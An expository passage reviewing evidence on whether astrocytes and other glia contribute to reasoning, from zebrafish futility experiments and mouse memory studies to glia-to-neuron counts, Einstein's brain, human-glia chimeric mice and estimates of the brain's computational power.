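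Researchers can also switch astrocytes on. In optogenetics, they give the cells a channel that opens in response to light. In chemogenetics, they give them a receptor for a drug that has little effect on other cells. If activating astrocytes changes behaviour, their activity is enough to cause the change under those conditions, but the calcium rise may be larger or last longer than any that occurs naturally. Tools designed for neurons can also affect astrocytes differently. One common chemogenetic receptor quiets neurons but raises calcium in astrocytes, so a researcher who assumed it switched astrocytes off would interpret the experiment backwards.

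None of these methods is convincing alone. The evidence is strongest when astrocytes become active shortly before the behaviour changes, blocking their activity prevents the change, and artificially triggering their activity produces it. The zebrafish experiments come closest to this.

### Zebrafish that stop swimming

A zebrafish larva swims along with whatever it sees moving beneath it, which keeps it from drifting downstream. Yu Mu, Misha Ahrens and colleagues used this reflex in *Glia Accumulate Evidence that Actions Are Futile and Suppress Unsuccessful Behavior* (2019). They placed larvae in a virtual reality where, whenever a larva tried to swim, the scene moved as if the fish had moved forward. Then they stopped the scene from responding, so swimming achieved nothing. After tens of seconds the fish gave up, and stayed passive for about as long.

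The researchers recorded calcium throughout the brain while this happened. Some neurons that release norepinephrine responded specifically to failed attempts. In radial astrocytes, the fish's counterpart of mammalian astrocytes, calcium built up as the failures accumulated. The researchers destroyed cells in some fish and activated them in others, and showed that the norepinephrine neurons activate the astrocytes, which then suppress swimming.

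The 2019 paper did not explain how a cell that cannot fire gets a fish to stop moving its tail. Chen, Duque and colleagues (2025), in *Norepinephrine changes behavioral state through astroglial purinergic signaling*, traced the steps:

1. Failed swims excite the norepinephrine neurons in the hindbrain.
2. Norepinephrine binds to α1 receptors on astrocytes, and calcium rises inside them.
3. The astrocytes release ATP, a molecule better known as the fuel of cells.
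4. Enzymes on the outer surface of cells convert the ATP to adenosine.
5. Adenosine activates a group of neurons that inhibit swimming.

Step 3 was the hardest to establish. The researchers used a sensor that glows when ATP is present outside cells. In seven fish, both astrocyte calcium and ATP rose during futile swimming. Neurons also contain ATP, and the sensor cannot show which cells released it. But ATP rose after every rise in astrocyte calcium, whereas neuronal activity predicted it poorly. In another group of fish, the researchers gave astrocytes a pump that removes calcium, and this also reduced the ATP. When they silenced the neurons with a drug and activated the astrocytes, ATP still rose.

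For step 4, the researchers first gave fish an inactive form of ATP that ultraviolet light activates. These fish became passive sooner than untreated ones. But blocking the main receptors for ATP did not prevent passivity, which suggested that something made from ATP was responsible. Blocking an enzyme that makes adenosine did reduce passivity, in a comparison of 16 treated fish with 16 controls. Caffeine, which blocks adenosine receptors, also reduced the time fish spent passive, though they struggled about as often as the others. Because caffeine has other effects, the researchers repeated the test with a drug that blocks only one type of adenosine receptor, A2B, and got a similar result.

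The fish swim harder before they give up. Norepinephrine causes this too, but through different receptors. A drug that blocks α1 receptors, and therefore the astrocytes' calcium response, kept the fish from giving up but did not reduce the earlier burst of effort. A drug that blocks β receptors reduced the burst. So the same chemical signal first increases effort and then, through astrocytes, stops it. Circuits of neurons often contain a similar arrangement, called feedforward inhibition, but there the inhibition follows the excitation by milliseconds rather than many seconds.

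Several of the imaging comparisons involved only four to seven fish per group, and most of the drugs reached the whole animal. Caffeine reduced the activity of the swim-inhibiting neurons without abolishing it, so either the dose was too low or there is another route. Still, about a dozen interventions at different points in the chain changed behaviour or chemistry in the direction the explanation predicts, and it is hard to think of a single flaw that would produce all of these results. The astrocytes also seem to do more than keep the neurons alive. Their calcium reflects a running total of recent failures, and the fish acts on that total.

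### The same signal in mice and flies

In May 2025, *Science* published the zebrafish paper and two companion papers in the same issue. One companion was by Lefton, Wu and colleagues, who had released a preprint, *Norepinephrine Signals Through Astrocytes To Modulate Synapses* (2024). They studied slices of hippocampus from adult mice, where norepinephrine weakens the connections between neurons. For about eighty years, most neuroscientists had assumed that norepinephrine does this by binding to receptors on the neurons.

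The researchers tested this by deleting the relevant receptor from one type of cell at a time. Norepinephrine weakened synapses as much as usual after they deleted the receptor from neurons, using a virus that reached nearly 90 percent of them, but it had no effect after they deleted the receptor from astrocytes. The complete loss of the effect is surprising, because the virus reached only about 76 percent of the astrocytes and the rest should still have had the receptor.

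When Lefton and colleagues left the receptor in place and suppressed the astrocytes' calcium instead, the result was slightly different. One method cut the calcium response to norepinephrine by 75 percent, and norepinephrine then weakened synapses by an average of 4.8 percent, about a fifth of its usual effect. They think the remaining fifth comes from the calcium they failed to suppress, but acknowledge that norepinephrine might be acting on neurons directly to a small extent.

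The rest of the chain resembles the one in fish. Slices from mice that lacked an enzyme for making adenosine did not respond to norepinephrine but responded normally to added adenosine. The last step differs. In fish, adenosine acts through A2B receptors to excite neurons that inhibit swimming. In the mouse hippocampus, it acts through A1 receptors, which reduce how much neurotransmitter neurons release. Because the experiments used brain slices, the mouse paper shows how norepinephrine affects synapses but not how it affects the mouse's behaviour.

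Guttenplan, Maxwell and colleagues (2025), in *GPCR signaling gates astrocyte responsiveness to neurotransmitters and control of neuronal activity*, found that in fruit flies a relative of norepinephrine controls whether astrocytes respond to other neurotransmitters. The same neurotransmitter can therefore affect an astrocyte when the fly is aroused but not when it is calm. This is a simple conditional operation, in which a response requires two inputs at once. A single artificial neuron of the kind described earlier can do the same. With both weights set to 1 and b set to −1, its output is above zero only when both inputs are on.

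*More Than Mortar*, a review of glia in development and disease, describes an older fly study that found a similar chain in larvae. Relatives of norepinephrine raised calcium in astrocytes. The astrocytes then released something, possibly ATP, that acted on adenosine receptors of dopamine neurons. Without this signal, the larvae did not respond normally to smells or to being startled.

So fish, mice and flies share much of this machinery, which makes it much less likely that the zebrafish result is peculiar to one species. The pathway on its own can't explain why people reason better than fly larvae, and neither can the presence of neurons, since flies have those too. The difference must come from something about the number of cells or how evolution has arranged them, and it could involve astrocytes, neurons or both.

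### Fear memories

A mouse that has received a mild electric shock in a cage will freeze when it returns to that cage. Some of the neurons that were active during the shock become part of the physical record of the memory, called an engram. Neuroscientists have shown this by labelling those neurons and reactivating them later, which can make the mouse freeze in a cage where it has never been shocked.

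Williamson and colleagues did a similar experiment with astrocytes in *Learning-associated astrocyte ensembles regulate memory recall* (2024). They used the gene c-Fos, which many cells switch on after a burst of activity. When mice learned to fear the cage, a small proportion of their hippocampal astrocytes switched on c-Fos, and these tended to lie close to engram neurons. When the researchers later reactivated these astrocytes, the mice behaved as if they remembered the shock. Deleting the gene NFIA from the same astrocytes impaired recall.

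Jun Nagai's group studied the following days in *The astrocytic ensemble acts as a multiday trace to stabilize memory* (2025). They found that c-Fos appeared more widely in astrocytes when mice recalled the fear than when they first learned it. They propose that the first experience primes the astrocytes, which produce extra receptors for norepinephrine over the next day or more. If the animal then meets the danger again, norepinephrine and the activity of nearby engram neurons together switch the primed astrocytes on. When the researchers silenced the astrocytes that recall had activated in the amygdala, a region important for fear, the memory was less stable the next time. Such a mechanism would be a sensible way to choose which memories to keep, because a frightening experience that happens repeatedly is probably worth remembering.

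Gaborit and colleagues add a third study, of the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in reward. Raising or lowering the activity of a set of astrocytes there changed how strongly mice connected a signal with a reward. The review concludes from the three studies that such groups of astrocytes are both sufficient and necessary for recall. That is too strong for the amygdala, where the review describes only silencing the cells. Silencing can show that recall depends on them, but not that activating them would bring a memory back.

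Nobody has settled whether astrocytes hold part of the memory. Williamson and colleagues count them as an active component of the engram, whereas Nagai thinks it is too early to say. The evidence so far fits at least two possibilities. The astrocytes might store something about what happened, or the neurons might store all of it and the astrocytes near them might make those neurons easier to excite. In the second case, activating the astrocytes would still bring the memory back, even though they store none of it.

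One way to tell these apart would be to give a mouse two memories whose engram neurons lie close together, then activate only the astrocytes labelled during one of them. If the mouse consistently recalled that memory and not the other, the astrocytes would have to be contributing something specific. A single astrocyte touches synapses that belong to many memories, so it could hardly do this by becoming active as a whole, and its branches might have to act separately. They sometimes do, since many calcium signals stay within a small part of the cell. According to Gaborit and colleagues, the signal spreads through the whole astrocyte only when about a quarter of its branches are active within a short time.

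Activating astrocytes can also strengthen a memory. Adamsky and colleagues reported in 2018 that mice remembered better when researchers used a designer drug to activate hippocampal astrocytes during learning. Activating neurons directly made memory worse. The difference seems to arise because the astrocytes boosted neurons that were already taking part in learning, whereas direct stimulation excited neurons indiscriminately. The effect depends on the brain region. In the central amygdala, similar activation of astrocytes quiets neurons and reduces fear.

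Astrocytes may also coordinate over longer distances. In a 2026 Nature paper, Cooper and colleagues mapped networks of astrocytes, joined by tiny channels, that run through much of the mouse brain. If these networks carry signals that affect behaviour, a wiring diagram of neurons leaves out relevant connections. A map cannot show whether the networks carry such signals, so researchers would need to cut particular links in a living mouse and see what changed.

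### Do astrocytes release transmitters in a healthy brain?

Neuroscientists have argued for decades about gliotransmission, in which astrocytes release substances that act on neurons. Hardly anyone disputes that astrocytes can do this under some conditions. In *Role for astroglial α1-adrenoreceptors in gliotransmission and control of synaptic plasticity*, Pankratov and Lalo (2015) activated receptors on astrocytes in slices of mouse cortex and detected bursts of ATP-driven current in neighbouring neurons. Filling the astrocytes with a toxin that blocks the release of packaged molecules reduced the bursts. The review *Astrocyte Heterogeneity in Regulation of Synaptic Activity* describes astrocytes in the hippocampus that strengthen synapses by releasing glutamate after one pattern of stimulation and weaken them by releasing ATP after another.

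Researchers disagree about whether any of this happens in a healthy, undisturbed brain. In 2018 Todd Fiacco and Ken McCarthy argued that it does not. They pointed out that many experiments used cultured cells or stimuli far stronger than astrocytes normally receive. When researchers gave astrocytes an engineered receptor and used it to raise calcium in those cells, nearby neurons showed no effect. Iaroslav Savtchouk and Andrea Volterra replied that astrocytes and their calcium signals vary a great deal, so one negative result can't be generalized to all of them.

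The genetic tools have also caused problems. Much of the early evidence from behaving animals came from mice with a gene, dnSNARE, that was meant to block release from astrocytes only. These mice had memory problems. But in 2014 Fujita and colleagues found that the gene was also active in neurons, where it could interfere with ordinary neurotransmission. It's therefore unclear how much of the memory impairment came from blocking release from astrocytes. The source of some of the substances is also in question. In 2012 Lovatt and colleagues attributed the adenosine that restrains excited synapses to neurons rather than to ATP from astrocytes.

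In 2023 de Ceglia, Volterra and colleagues offered a partial explanation for the conflicting results on glutamate. They sorted hippocampal astrocytes into nine groups according to which genes were active, and only one small group had the machinery to package glutamate and release it rapidly, as neurons do. These astrocytes were concentrated in certain places, so whether researchers saw release would have depended on where they recorded. Deleting a protein that astrocytes need to package glutamate impaired both the long-lasting strengthening of synapses and the animals' memory. If the finding holds up, some astrocytes do release glutamate under normal conditions, but most in the hippocampus probably don't.

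The zebrafish experiments strengthen the case for ATP. Chen and colleagues noted that in many cases researchers still disagree about whether ATP and adenosine from astrocytes matter for behaviour, partly because earlier work relied on artificial activation or on tissue outside the body. Their main experiment avoided both problems by measuring ATP in a living fish as it responded to the failure of its own swimming in virtual reality.

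The best evidence on the other side comes from mice without a calcium channel called IP3R2. *Characterization of the Astrocyte Calcium Response to Norepinephrine* explains that when norepinephrine or another signal binds to an astrocyte, calcium escapes from a store inside the cell mainly through this channel. If those calcium signals were important, mice without the channel in their astrocytes should behave abnormally. In 2014 Petravicz, Boyt and McCarthy gave such mice a broad set of tests and found nothing wrong. The mice had normal movement and senses, and showed no more anxiety or despair than other mice. They also learned as well as others in the Morris water maze, where a mouse must remember the position of a platform hidden under cloudy water.

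Later work found problems that those tests would have missed. In 2019 Pinto-Duarte and colleagues reported that mice without IP3R2 learned normally and had normal memory after one or two days, but remembered places, objects and fears poorly after two to four weeks. Reviews have since cited deficits in working memory, the ability to hold information for a short time while using it. The standard water maze tests this very little, because the platform stays in the same place every day. Tests of working memory usually change the answer on every trial, so an animal must keep track of recent information, such as which arm of a maze it has just visited. There is also some evidence from synapses. According to Muñoz de León-López, Navarro-Lobato and Khan (2025), in *The Role of Astrocytes in Synaptic Dysfunction and Memory Deficits*, some forms of lasting synaptic strengthening require calcium released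 through IP3R2.

These mouse experiments don't settle the matter for either side. The mice keep some calcium signals in the fine branches of their astrocytes, and they have had their whole lives to compensate for the missing channel. The 2019 mice also lacked the channel in every cell of the body, so their poor memory may not be entirely due to astrocytes. But anyone who thinks the brain's moment-to-moment computation depends on large calcium signals in astrocytes has to explain why mice could lose most of these signals and still learn a maze.

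Astrocytes could influence neurons even if they released no neurotransmitters, by changing how quickly they remove them from around neurons. *Astrocyte Ca2+ Influx Negatively Regulates Neuronal Activity* describes flies that became paralysed within moments when researchers sharply raised calcium in their astrocytes. At the same time, the number of transporters that astrocytes use to remove GABA, a neurotransmitter that quiets neurons, fell. With fewer transporters, GABA would linger and silence the neurons. The dispute over whether astrocytes release neurotransmitters therefore affects the claim that glia send specific messages, but not the broader claim that they influence thinking.

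### The tests closest to reasoning

Most of the experiments measured whether an animal moved, froze, found a place or recognised an object. A few come closer to reasoning. Andrianov and Gaisler-Salomon list studies that used attentional set-shifting, in which a rat digs for food in one of two bowls that differ in smell and filling. The rat first learns that smell indicates which bowl has the food. The experimenters then change the rule so that the filling indicates it, and the rat has to stop attending to smell. Rats with damaged astrocytes in the prefrontal cortex, a region important for planning and flexible behaviour, were worse at this. In one study, activating astrocytes there improved performance.

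Discovering that a rule has changed is a small part of reasoning. The rat can do it by trial and error, without combining two facts to reach a third. Some animal tests do require that. In 1997 Dusek and Eichenbaum taught rats to prefer odour A to B, B to C, C to D and D to E, and then offered them B and D, which they had never met together. Normal rats chose B. Rats with damaged connections to the hippocampus had learned all the original pairs but chose between B and D more or less at random. None of the astrocyte experiments described here used a test like this. It would be well worth trying, because it could distinguish a problem with inference from a failure to remember the pairs.

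Even a clear failure on such a test would not establish what the astrocytes had contributed. In one of the set-shifting studies, published in 2014, Lima and colleagues injected the astrocyte toxin into the prefrontal cortex of rats. The rats had trouble with set-shifting, working memory and reversing a rule they had learned. But over the following days neurons in the area also died, and many of the surviving neurons lost some of their branches, so damage to neurons may have caused the impairments. *A New Outlook on Mental Illnesses* reviews experiments in which injecting the toxin into the prefrontal cortex also made animals behave as if depressed. A depressed rat may do badly on a puzzle for reasons unrelated to its ability to solve it.

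Deleting a single gene avoids most of this damage, but it can still indirectly disturb the astrocytes' housekeeping. Thinking may then suffer even if astrocytes do none of it, just as it suffers when the heart fails. Experiments in which activating astrocytes improves performance are somewhat better evidence, because dying neurons can't explain an improvement. They still don't show that astrocytes compute, since coffee also improves people's performance on many tasks without doing any computation.

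To show that a cell performs a computation, researchers need to know what information reaches it, what it does with that information, and whether changing the result changes behaviour predictably. The evidence on zebrafish astrocytes meets this standard reasonably well. Calcium builds up in these cells as swims fail, and the fish stops swimming when the level is high enough or when a researcher raises it artificially. No experiment has shown anything comparable for a step in a chain of reasoning. Experiments have shown that astrocytes control slower and more general processes, such as how long an animal persists, which synapses change, and whether a memory is still stable days later.

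A person working on a hard problem, such as a proof, also has to decide when an approach has failed often enough to abandon it. The fish's astrocytes enable a very simple version of that decision. If people use their astrocytes in the same way, glia contribute to human reasoning in an ordinary and rather important sense. But the fish's version requires only a slow tally of failures and a threshold for giving up, which a few artificial units could also implement.

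## Human brains, other species and the case for special glia

Fish, flies and mice share much of the astrocyte machinery that people have, so glia can explain why people reason better than other animals only if human glia are unusual. People might have more glia for each neuron, or their glia might be more capable. The evidence is better for the second idea than for the first, which was popular for decades but rests largely on mistaken numbers.

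### Ten glia for every neuron

For about half a century, neuroscientists generally believed that the human brain contains 100 billion neurons and a trillion glia. In 2004, the neuroscientist R. Douglas Fields wrote in Scientific American's *The Other Half of the Brain* that glia outnumber neurons nine to one. He also wrote that the proportion of glia rises as animals "move up the evolutionary ladder", and suggested that more glia, or a more potent kind, might make some people geniuses.

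No cell count had ever produced the figure of a trillion glia. *The search for true numbers of neurons and glial cells* (2016), a review of 150 years of cell counting, concludes that counts from stained slices of brain had always supported a ratio of about one glial cell to one neuron.

Azevedo, Carvalho and colleagues (2009), in *Equal numbers of neuronal and nonneuronal cells make the human brain*, used a different method on the brains of four men aged 50 to 71. They ground up the tissue in detergent, which breaks cells open but leaves their nuclei whole, and shook the liquid until the nuclei were evenly spread. Then they counted the nuclei in small samples and used the counts to estimate the total. They identified the neurons with an antibody that sticks to the nuclei of most neurons. The brains averaged 86.1 billion neurons and 84.6 billion other cells. Since the other cells include those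 of blood vessels, there are probably somewhat fewer glia than neurons.

The exact figures are uncertain. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, calculates that a sample of four brains only places the average for men between 73 and 99 billion neurons. The one other whole-brain study he found, of five elderly women, averaged 67 billion, and he sees no clear explanation for the difference. But only a far larger error would restore the old ratio of glia to neurons. According to Scientific American's *Know Your Neurons*, the glia specialist Ben Barres remained convinced that glia make up at least 80 percent of human brain cells, based on calculations about DNA in the developing brain. With 86 billion neurons, that would require about 344 billion glia, four times the number of non-neuronal cells that Azevedo and colleagues counted.

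### What the ratio depends on

The ratio varies widely within one brain. Azevedo and colleagues found 0.23 non-neuronal cells per neuron in the cerebellum (at the back of the brain), 1.48 in the grey matter of the cerebral cortex, and 11.35 in the brainstem and other deep structures. The cerebellum's ratio is low because it contains a huge number of very small neurons, about 80 percent of all the neurons in the brain, not because it is short of glia.

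Azevedo's group thinks this comes from how brains grow. Glia arrive late, in tissue that already consists almost entirely of neurons, and multiply until they have filled the available space. Glia are all roughly the same size, so a cubic millimetre takes about as many of them whether it holds many small neurons or a few large ones. The ratio is just one density divided by another:

glia per neuron = (glia per mm³) / (neurons per mm³)

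If two pieces of tissue both have 40,000 glia per cubic millimetre, but one has 40,000 neurons and the other 10,000, their glia-to-neuron ratios are 1 and 4. In the elephant brain, too, the ratio varies mainly because neuron density does. Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014), in *The elephant brain in numbers*, measured cell densities throughout the brain of one adult male. Neurons were about 200 times as dense in the cerebellum as in the medulla, while the density of other cells varied by a factor of less than three across all the structures they listed.

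Pinto-Duarte, Bogue and colleagues (2025), in *Conservation of glial density and cell-type ratios within a brain region*, extended this by comparing species. In a part of the cortex that handles smell, they found about 43,500 glia per cubic millimetre across nine mammals, and the human figure was 42,000. People have about 1.5 million glia there and mice about 80,000, but only because the human region is larger. Other regions have their own typical densities, such as 11,000 in the entorhinal cortex, which helps with navigation. They also analysed gene activity in an area of the temporal cortex and found that the proportions of astrocytes, microglia and oligodendrocytes were about the same in people, chimpanzees, gorillas, macaques and marmosets.

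Larger brains do tend to have more glia per neuron, and Pinto-Duarte and colleagues derive a formula for this in the neocortex, the layered outer part of the brain. Earlier studies had found about 21,000 glia per cubic millimetre there, and about 100,000 neurons beneath each square millimetre of surface, however thick the cortex was. If the cortex is T millimetres thick, then:

glia per neuron = (21,000 × T) / 100,000 = 0.21 × T

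Cortical thickness grows roughly as the fourth root of brain weight. A brain 16 times as heavy therefore has a cortex about twice as thick and about twice as many glia per neuron. The derivation uses only geometry and cell densities, so the ratio of glia to neurons would rise this way even if glia had nothing to do with intelligence.

The formula isn't universal, because the elephant has only about 10,750 neurons beneath each square millimetre of cortex, compared with about 80,000 in people. As a result, its cortical grey matter has 10.6 other cells per neuron, seven times the human figure. If a high ratio made an animal clever, elephants would be far cleverer than people.

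The cell counts don't establish Pinto-Duarte and colleagues' conclusion that a circuit's function depends as much on its glia as on its neurons. Glial density would also be constant if each cell only maintained a fixed volume of tissue, and Azevedo and colleagues suggest that the density reflects metabolic maintenance and support.

### Einstein's brain

Fields's example of a genius with extra glia was Albert Einstein. Thomas Harvey, the pathologist who performed the autopsy in 1955, took the brain home and over the years gave pieces to researchers. In 1985 Marian Diamond of the University of California, Berkeley, published a study with Harvey and two other colleagues that compared tissue from two areas in each of Einstein's hemispheres with tissue from the same areas in 11 other men. In area 39 of the left hemisphere, Einstein had about 73 percent more glia per neuron than the other men's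 average. The other three places showed no significant difference.

By the usual standard, a comparison is significant if chance would produce such a difference less than 5 percent of the time. With four independent comparisons, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19 percent. But Diamond's group had also counted each type of cell separately. The psychologist Terence Hines, a persistent critic of the study, counted 28 comparisons in total. If they were all independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95²⁸, or about 76 percent. They weren't fully independent, so that figure is too precise. Still, one significant result out of 28 is about what chance would produce.

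The comparison group was also a poor match. Einstein died at 76, while the other men died at an average age of 64, and the balance of neurons and glia may change with age. Even if the difference was real, Einstein's thinking might have caused it rather than resulted from it. In the 1960s Diamond found that rats kept with toys and companions developed more glia in their cortex than rats kept in bare cages. Pinto-Duarte and colleagues say that to find out whether the ratio matters, researchers would have to check systematically whether people with high cognitive ability have above-average ratios and vice versa.

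### Larger astrocytes

The anatomy of individual human astrocytes is a better argument than their number. In 2009 Nancy Ann Oberheim, Maiken Nedergaard and colleagues examined astrocytes in human cortex, including live tissue that surgeons had removed from patients. The most common type was 2.6 times as wide as in rodents and had ten times as many main branches. Calcium waves moved about four times as fast, at 36 micrometres per second, though at that speed a wave still takes nearly half a minute to travel one millimetre. Oberheim's group suggested that this complexity helped make the human brain more capable. *Functional Implications of the Glia/Neuron Ratio in Vertebrate's Brain Physiology and Evolution* (2025), a review that has not been peer-reviewed, takes up the idea that human intelligence evolved through better glial support as well as more neurons.

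The figure of 2 million synapses per human astrocyte is the top of a range estimated by Oberheim's group. From the size of an astrocyte's territory and the density of synapses, the group estimated 270,000 to 2 million in humans, compared with 20,000 to 120,000 in rodents. But a cell 2.6 times as wide takes up nearly 18 times the volume, and Pinto-Duarte and colleagues found that astrocytes are packed about as densely in people as in mice, at least in the region they examined. Both findings can be right only if neighbouring astrocytes overlap much more in people, and earlier anatomical studies did find more overlap in people and ferrets than in mice. In that case, many of the synapses counted for one astrocyte are also within reach of its neighbours.

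It is also unclear how much of this is distinctively human. Ferrets, macaques and chimpanzees also have larger astrocytes than mice, which Pinto-Duarte and colleagues see as a possible sign that astrocytes tend to be larger in larger species. Oberheim's group described two kinds of astrocyte that rodents lack. One sends long fibres down from the surface of the cortex, and marmosets have it as well. The other has long fibres with regularly spaced beads. In 2022 Carmen Falcone and colleagues looked for beaded astrocytes in a wide range of primates and found them only in people and other apes, though not in every individual. They suspect these are ordinary astrocytes that develop beads under certain conditions.

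A comparison with mice therefore exaggerates the case for special glia. Chimpanzees share at least some of these features but can't do algebra. Human astrocytes may differ from chimpanzee astrocytes in some way that matters, but the fact that they are larger than mouse astrocytes is not evidence of that.

### Mice with human glia

In 2013 Xiaoning Han, Steven Goldman, Nedergaard and colleagues injected human glial progenitor cells, which can multiply and turn into astrocytes, into the brains of newborn mice whose defective immune systems did not reject them. By adulthood, much of the mice's forebrain contained human glia. The human astrocytes kept their large size and connected to the mouse astrocytes around them, and their calcium signals spread about three times as fast as those of mouse astrocytes.

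The researchers then gave the mice four learning tests. In the Barnes maze, a mouse on a brightly lit table has to learn which hole around the edge leads to a dark hiding place. Another test measured whether mice noticed that a familiar object had moved. In the other two, mice learned to fear a sound or a place associated with a shock. Mice with human glia learned better than untreated mice in all four tests. Their synapses also strengthened more after repeated stimulation.

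The injection itself, or transplanted cells of any kind, might have affected learning, so other mice received glial progenitor cells from mice. These mice showed no improvement in learning or in the strengthening of synapses. This control is good but may not be perfect. If human cells spread more widely through a mouse's brain than transplanted mouse cells do, the two groups differed in the number of new glia as well as their species. The learning results also come from one set of behavioural tests by a single collaboration, and no independent group seems to have repeated them. A replication would be more useful than further debate about what the results mean.

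If the result is right, it would be the best evidence so far that something about human glia improves learning. It is hard to explain as maintenance alone, because the mice's own glia already kept their neurons healthy. But the mice only became faster at learning tasks that normal mice can also learn, and none of the tests required an inference like the one about odours B and D.

The proposed mechanism is also fairly simple. Han's group traced at least part of the effect to TNFα, a signalling molecule better known for its role in inflammation, which leads neurons to put more glutamate receptors at their synapses. A drug that reduces TNFα also reduced the advantage. If each experience changes synapses more, the effect resembles a larger η, the step size in the update rule for artificial networks. Engineers already choose η freely, so this would be a poor candidate for something AI lacks.

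Changes to neurons can make mice learn better too. Humans have a gene called SRGAP2C that other apes lack, which arose when part of an older gene was copied. In 2021 Ewoud Schmidt, Franck Polleux and colleagues reported that when neurons in the cortex of mice carried this gene, they received more connections from elsewhere in the cortex, and the mice were better at learning to tell textures apart. So even if human glia improve learning, they aren't the only human feature that does.

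### A scaled-up primate brain

Suzana Herculano-Houzel, one of the scientists behind the 2009 cell counts, thinks human brains follow the same rules as those of other primates. In *Cellular scaling rules for primate brains* (2007), she, Collins and colleagues found that a primate brain 11 times as large has about 10 times as many neurons and 12 times as many other cells. But in rodents, neurons get larger as brains do, so brain size grows faster than the number of neurons. Azevedo and colleagues note that a rodent brain with 100 billion neurons would weigh more than 45 kilograms. A primate brain with that many would weigh about 1.45 kilograms, close to the weight of a human brain.

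They then used the primate rules to predict how many cells a human brain should have, given the average weight of the four they had counted. The numbers are in billions:

| | Expected | Counted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons, whole brain | 93.8 | 86.1 | −8% |
| Other cells, whole brain | 113.2 | 84.6 | −25% |
| Neurons, cerebral cortex | 22.4 | 16.3 | −27% |
| Other cells, cerebral cortex | 99.0 | 60.8 | −39% |

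The match is looser than the phrase "scaled-up primate brain" suggests, especially in the cortex. Azevedo and colleagues reply that the six primate species used to derive the rules deviate from them about as much. But none of the six was a great ape, so the rules had to be extrapolated a long way to reach the human brain. The table does make the idea that humans evolved extra glia very hard to defend, because humans have fewer non-neuronal cells than the rules predict.

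Herculano-Houzel (2009) argues more broadly in *The Human Brain in Numbers* that the human brain is not exceptional among primates in its cellular composition. Its size sets it apart. According to *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution*, it contains more neurons than the brain of any other primate. This encourages people who favour the scaling explanation of AI, because if evolution produced human reasoning by adding more of the same cells, engineers might reach human-level reasoning by adding more of the same units.

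However, elephants have far more neurons than people, about 257 billion. Herculano-Houzel and colleagues answer that nearly 98 percent of these are in the cerebellum, perhaps because an elephant has to control its trunk. The elephant's cortex has only 5.6 billion neurons, about a third of the human number, and they think neurons in the cortex are the ones that matter for intelligence. This is plausible, but Herculano-Houzel had earlier proposed the combined number of neurons in the cortex and cerebellum as the best guide to cognitive ability, and by that measure elephants would rank well above people.

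Counting only cortical neurons may not work either. In 2014 Heidi Mortensen and colleagues estimated that the long-finned pilot whale, a large dolphin, has about 37 billion neurons in its neocortex, roughly twice as many as people. They sampled stained slices, so their figure isn't directly comparable with counts of nuclei from ground-up tissue. If their estimate is even approximately right, something besides the number of cortical neurons has to explain why people reason better than pilot whales.

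That something need not be glia. Counting cells doesn't reveal which cells connect to which, how long the brain stays easy to change in childhood, or which genes its cells use. SRGAP2C, for example, changes the connections that neurons receive, which a count of nuclei would miss. People also have language, which lets each person learn from what millions of others worked out. So Herculano-Houzel's finding undermines one version of the missing-mechanism claim, in which people reason because their brains contain an unusual proportion of some type of cell. It doesn't show whether more neurons alone would have been enough.

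### Genes associated with intelligence

Genetic studies can also suggest which cells matter for intelligence. In 2018 Jeanne Savage, Danielle Posthuma and colleagues combined data from 269,867 people who had taken various intelligence tests. They found 205 regions of the genome where common variants were associated with test scores, and linked these variants to about a thousand genes.

To connect genes with cells, they used measurements of how active each gene is in different types of mouse brain cell. The genes most specific to neurons tended to have the strongest associations with test scores, particularly those specific to pyramidal neurons in the hippocampus and medium spiny neurons in the striatum, a region involved in learning habits and choosing actions. If astrocytes were responsible for much of the variation in intelligence, the genes most specific to astrocytes should have stood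 out in this way. A study of how long 1.1 million people had stayed in education, published the same year by James Lee and colleagues, implicated genes involved in brain development and communication between neurons.

This is evidence against the idea that some people are cleverer than others mainly because they have better astrocytes. It is much weaker evidence about whether reasoning needs astrocytes at all. A genetic study can only detect effects of genes that differ between people. If everyone carries the same working version of a gene that astrocytes need, that gene will show no association with test scores, however important it is. For the same reason, such studies can't detect what separates people from chimpanzees. Data from mouse cells could also miss genes that only human astrocytes use.

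Comparisons of gene activity between species avoid some of these problems. In 2023 Nikolas Jorstad and colleagues compared individual cells from the temporal cortex of people, chimpanzees, gorillas, macaques and marmosets. Gene activity differed more between species in astrocytes, microglia and oligodendrocytes than in neurons, so glia can function very differently even in species with similar proportions of them. But gene activity in neurons had changed unusually fast in the human lineage. Supporters of either explanation could therefore cite one of these findings. Neither finding identifies a change that made people better at reasoning. To find one, researchers would have to alter the genes one at a time and test the effects, as Schmidt and Polleux did with SRGAP2C.

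## How much computation glia could add

Nobody knows what human glia contribute to reasoning, but researchers can estimate how much computation they could add. Artificial networks lose little by leaving glia out if that amount is small, but if glia do most of the brain's computation, estimates based on neurons are far too low and a machine might need much more hardware to match a person. The usual view, that glia at most double the total, is probably about right, although the arguments for it are weaker than they look. If researchers have overlooked a large amount of the brain's computation, it is more likely to happen inside neurons than in glia.

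### Counting signals at synapses

Most estimates start from spikes, the bursts of electricity that neurons send down their axons, and count how many arrive at synapses:

operations per second = synapses × spikes per synapse per second × operations per spike

*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) uses 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, 0.1 to 1 spikes per second and 1 to 100 FLOP per spike. The low figures multiply to 10¹³ FLOP per second and the high ones to 10¹⁷.

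Many earlier estimates assumed about 100 spikes per second. Carlsmith prefers a much lower rate, mainly because spikes use a lot of energy. In 2003 Peter Lennie calculated that if neurons in the cortex averaged 1.8 spikes per second, they would need more energy than the whole brain normally uses.

The low figure of 1 FLOP per spike assumes that an incoming spike simply raises or lowers the receiving neuron's voltage by an amount that depends on the synapse's strength, which a computer can imitate with one addition. The high figure of 100 also allows for the way this effect rises and fades over time, and for changes in the synapse during learning. Calculating whether the neuron fires takes further computation. A popular simplified model of this, by Eugene Izhikevich, uses 13 FLOP per millisecond per neuron, or about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for 10¹¹ neurons. Cruder and more detailed models give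 a range of about 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second.

Carlsmith concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is more likely than not to be enough to match the brain's performance, given the right software. He puts the chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP per second is needed at less than 10 percent. He compares this way of estimating to counting the bricks in an old bridge. That many bricks are enough to cross the river, but a better design might need fewer.

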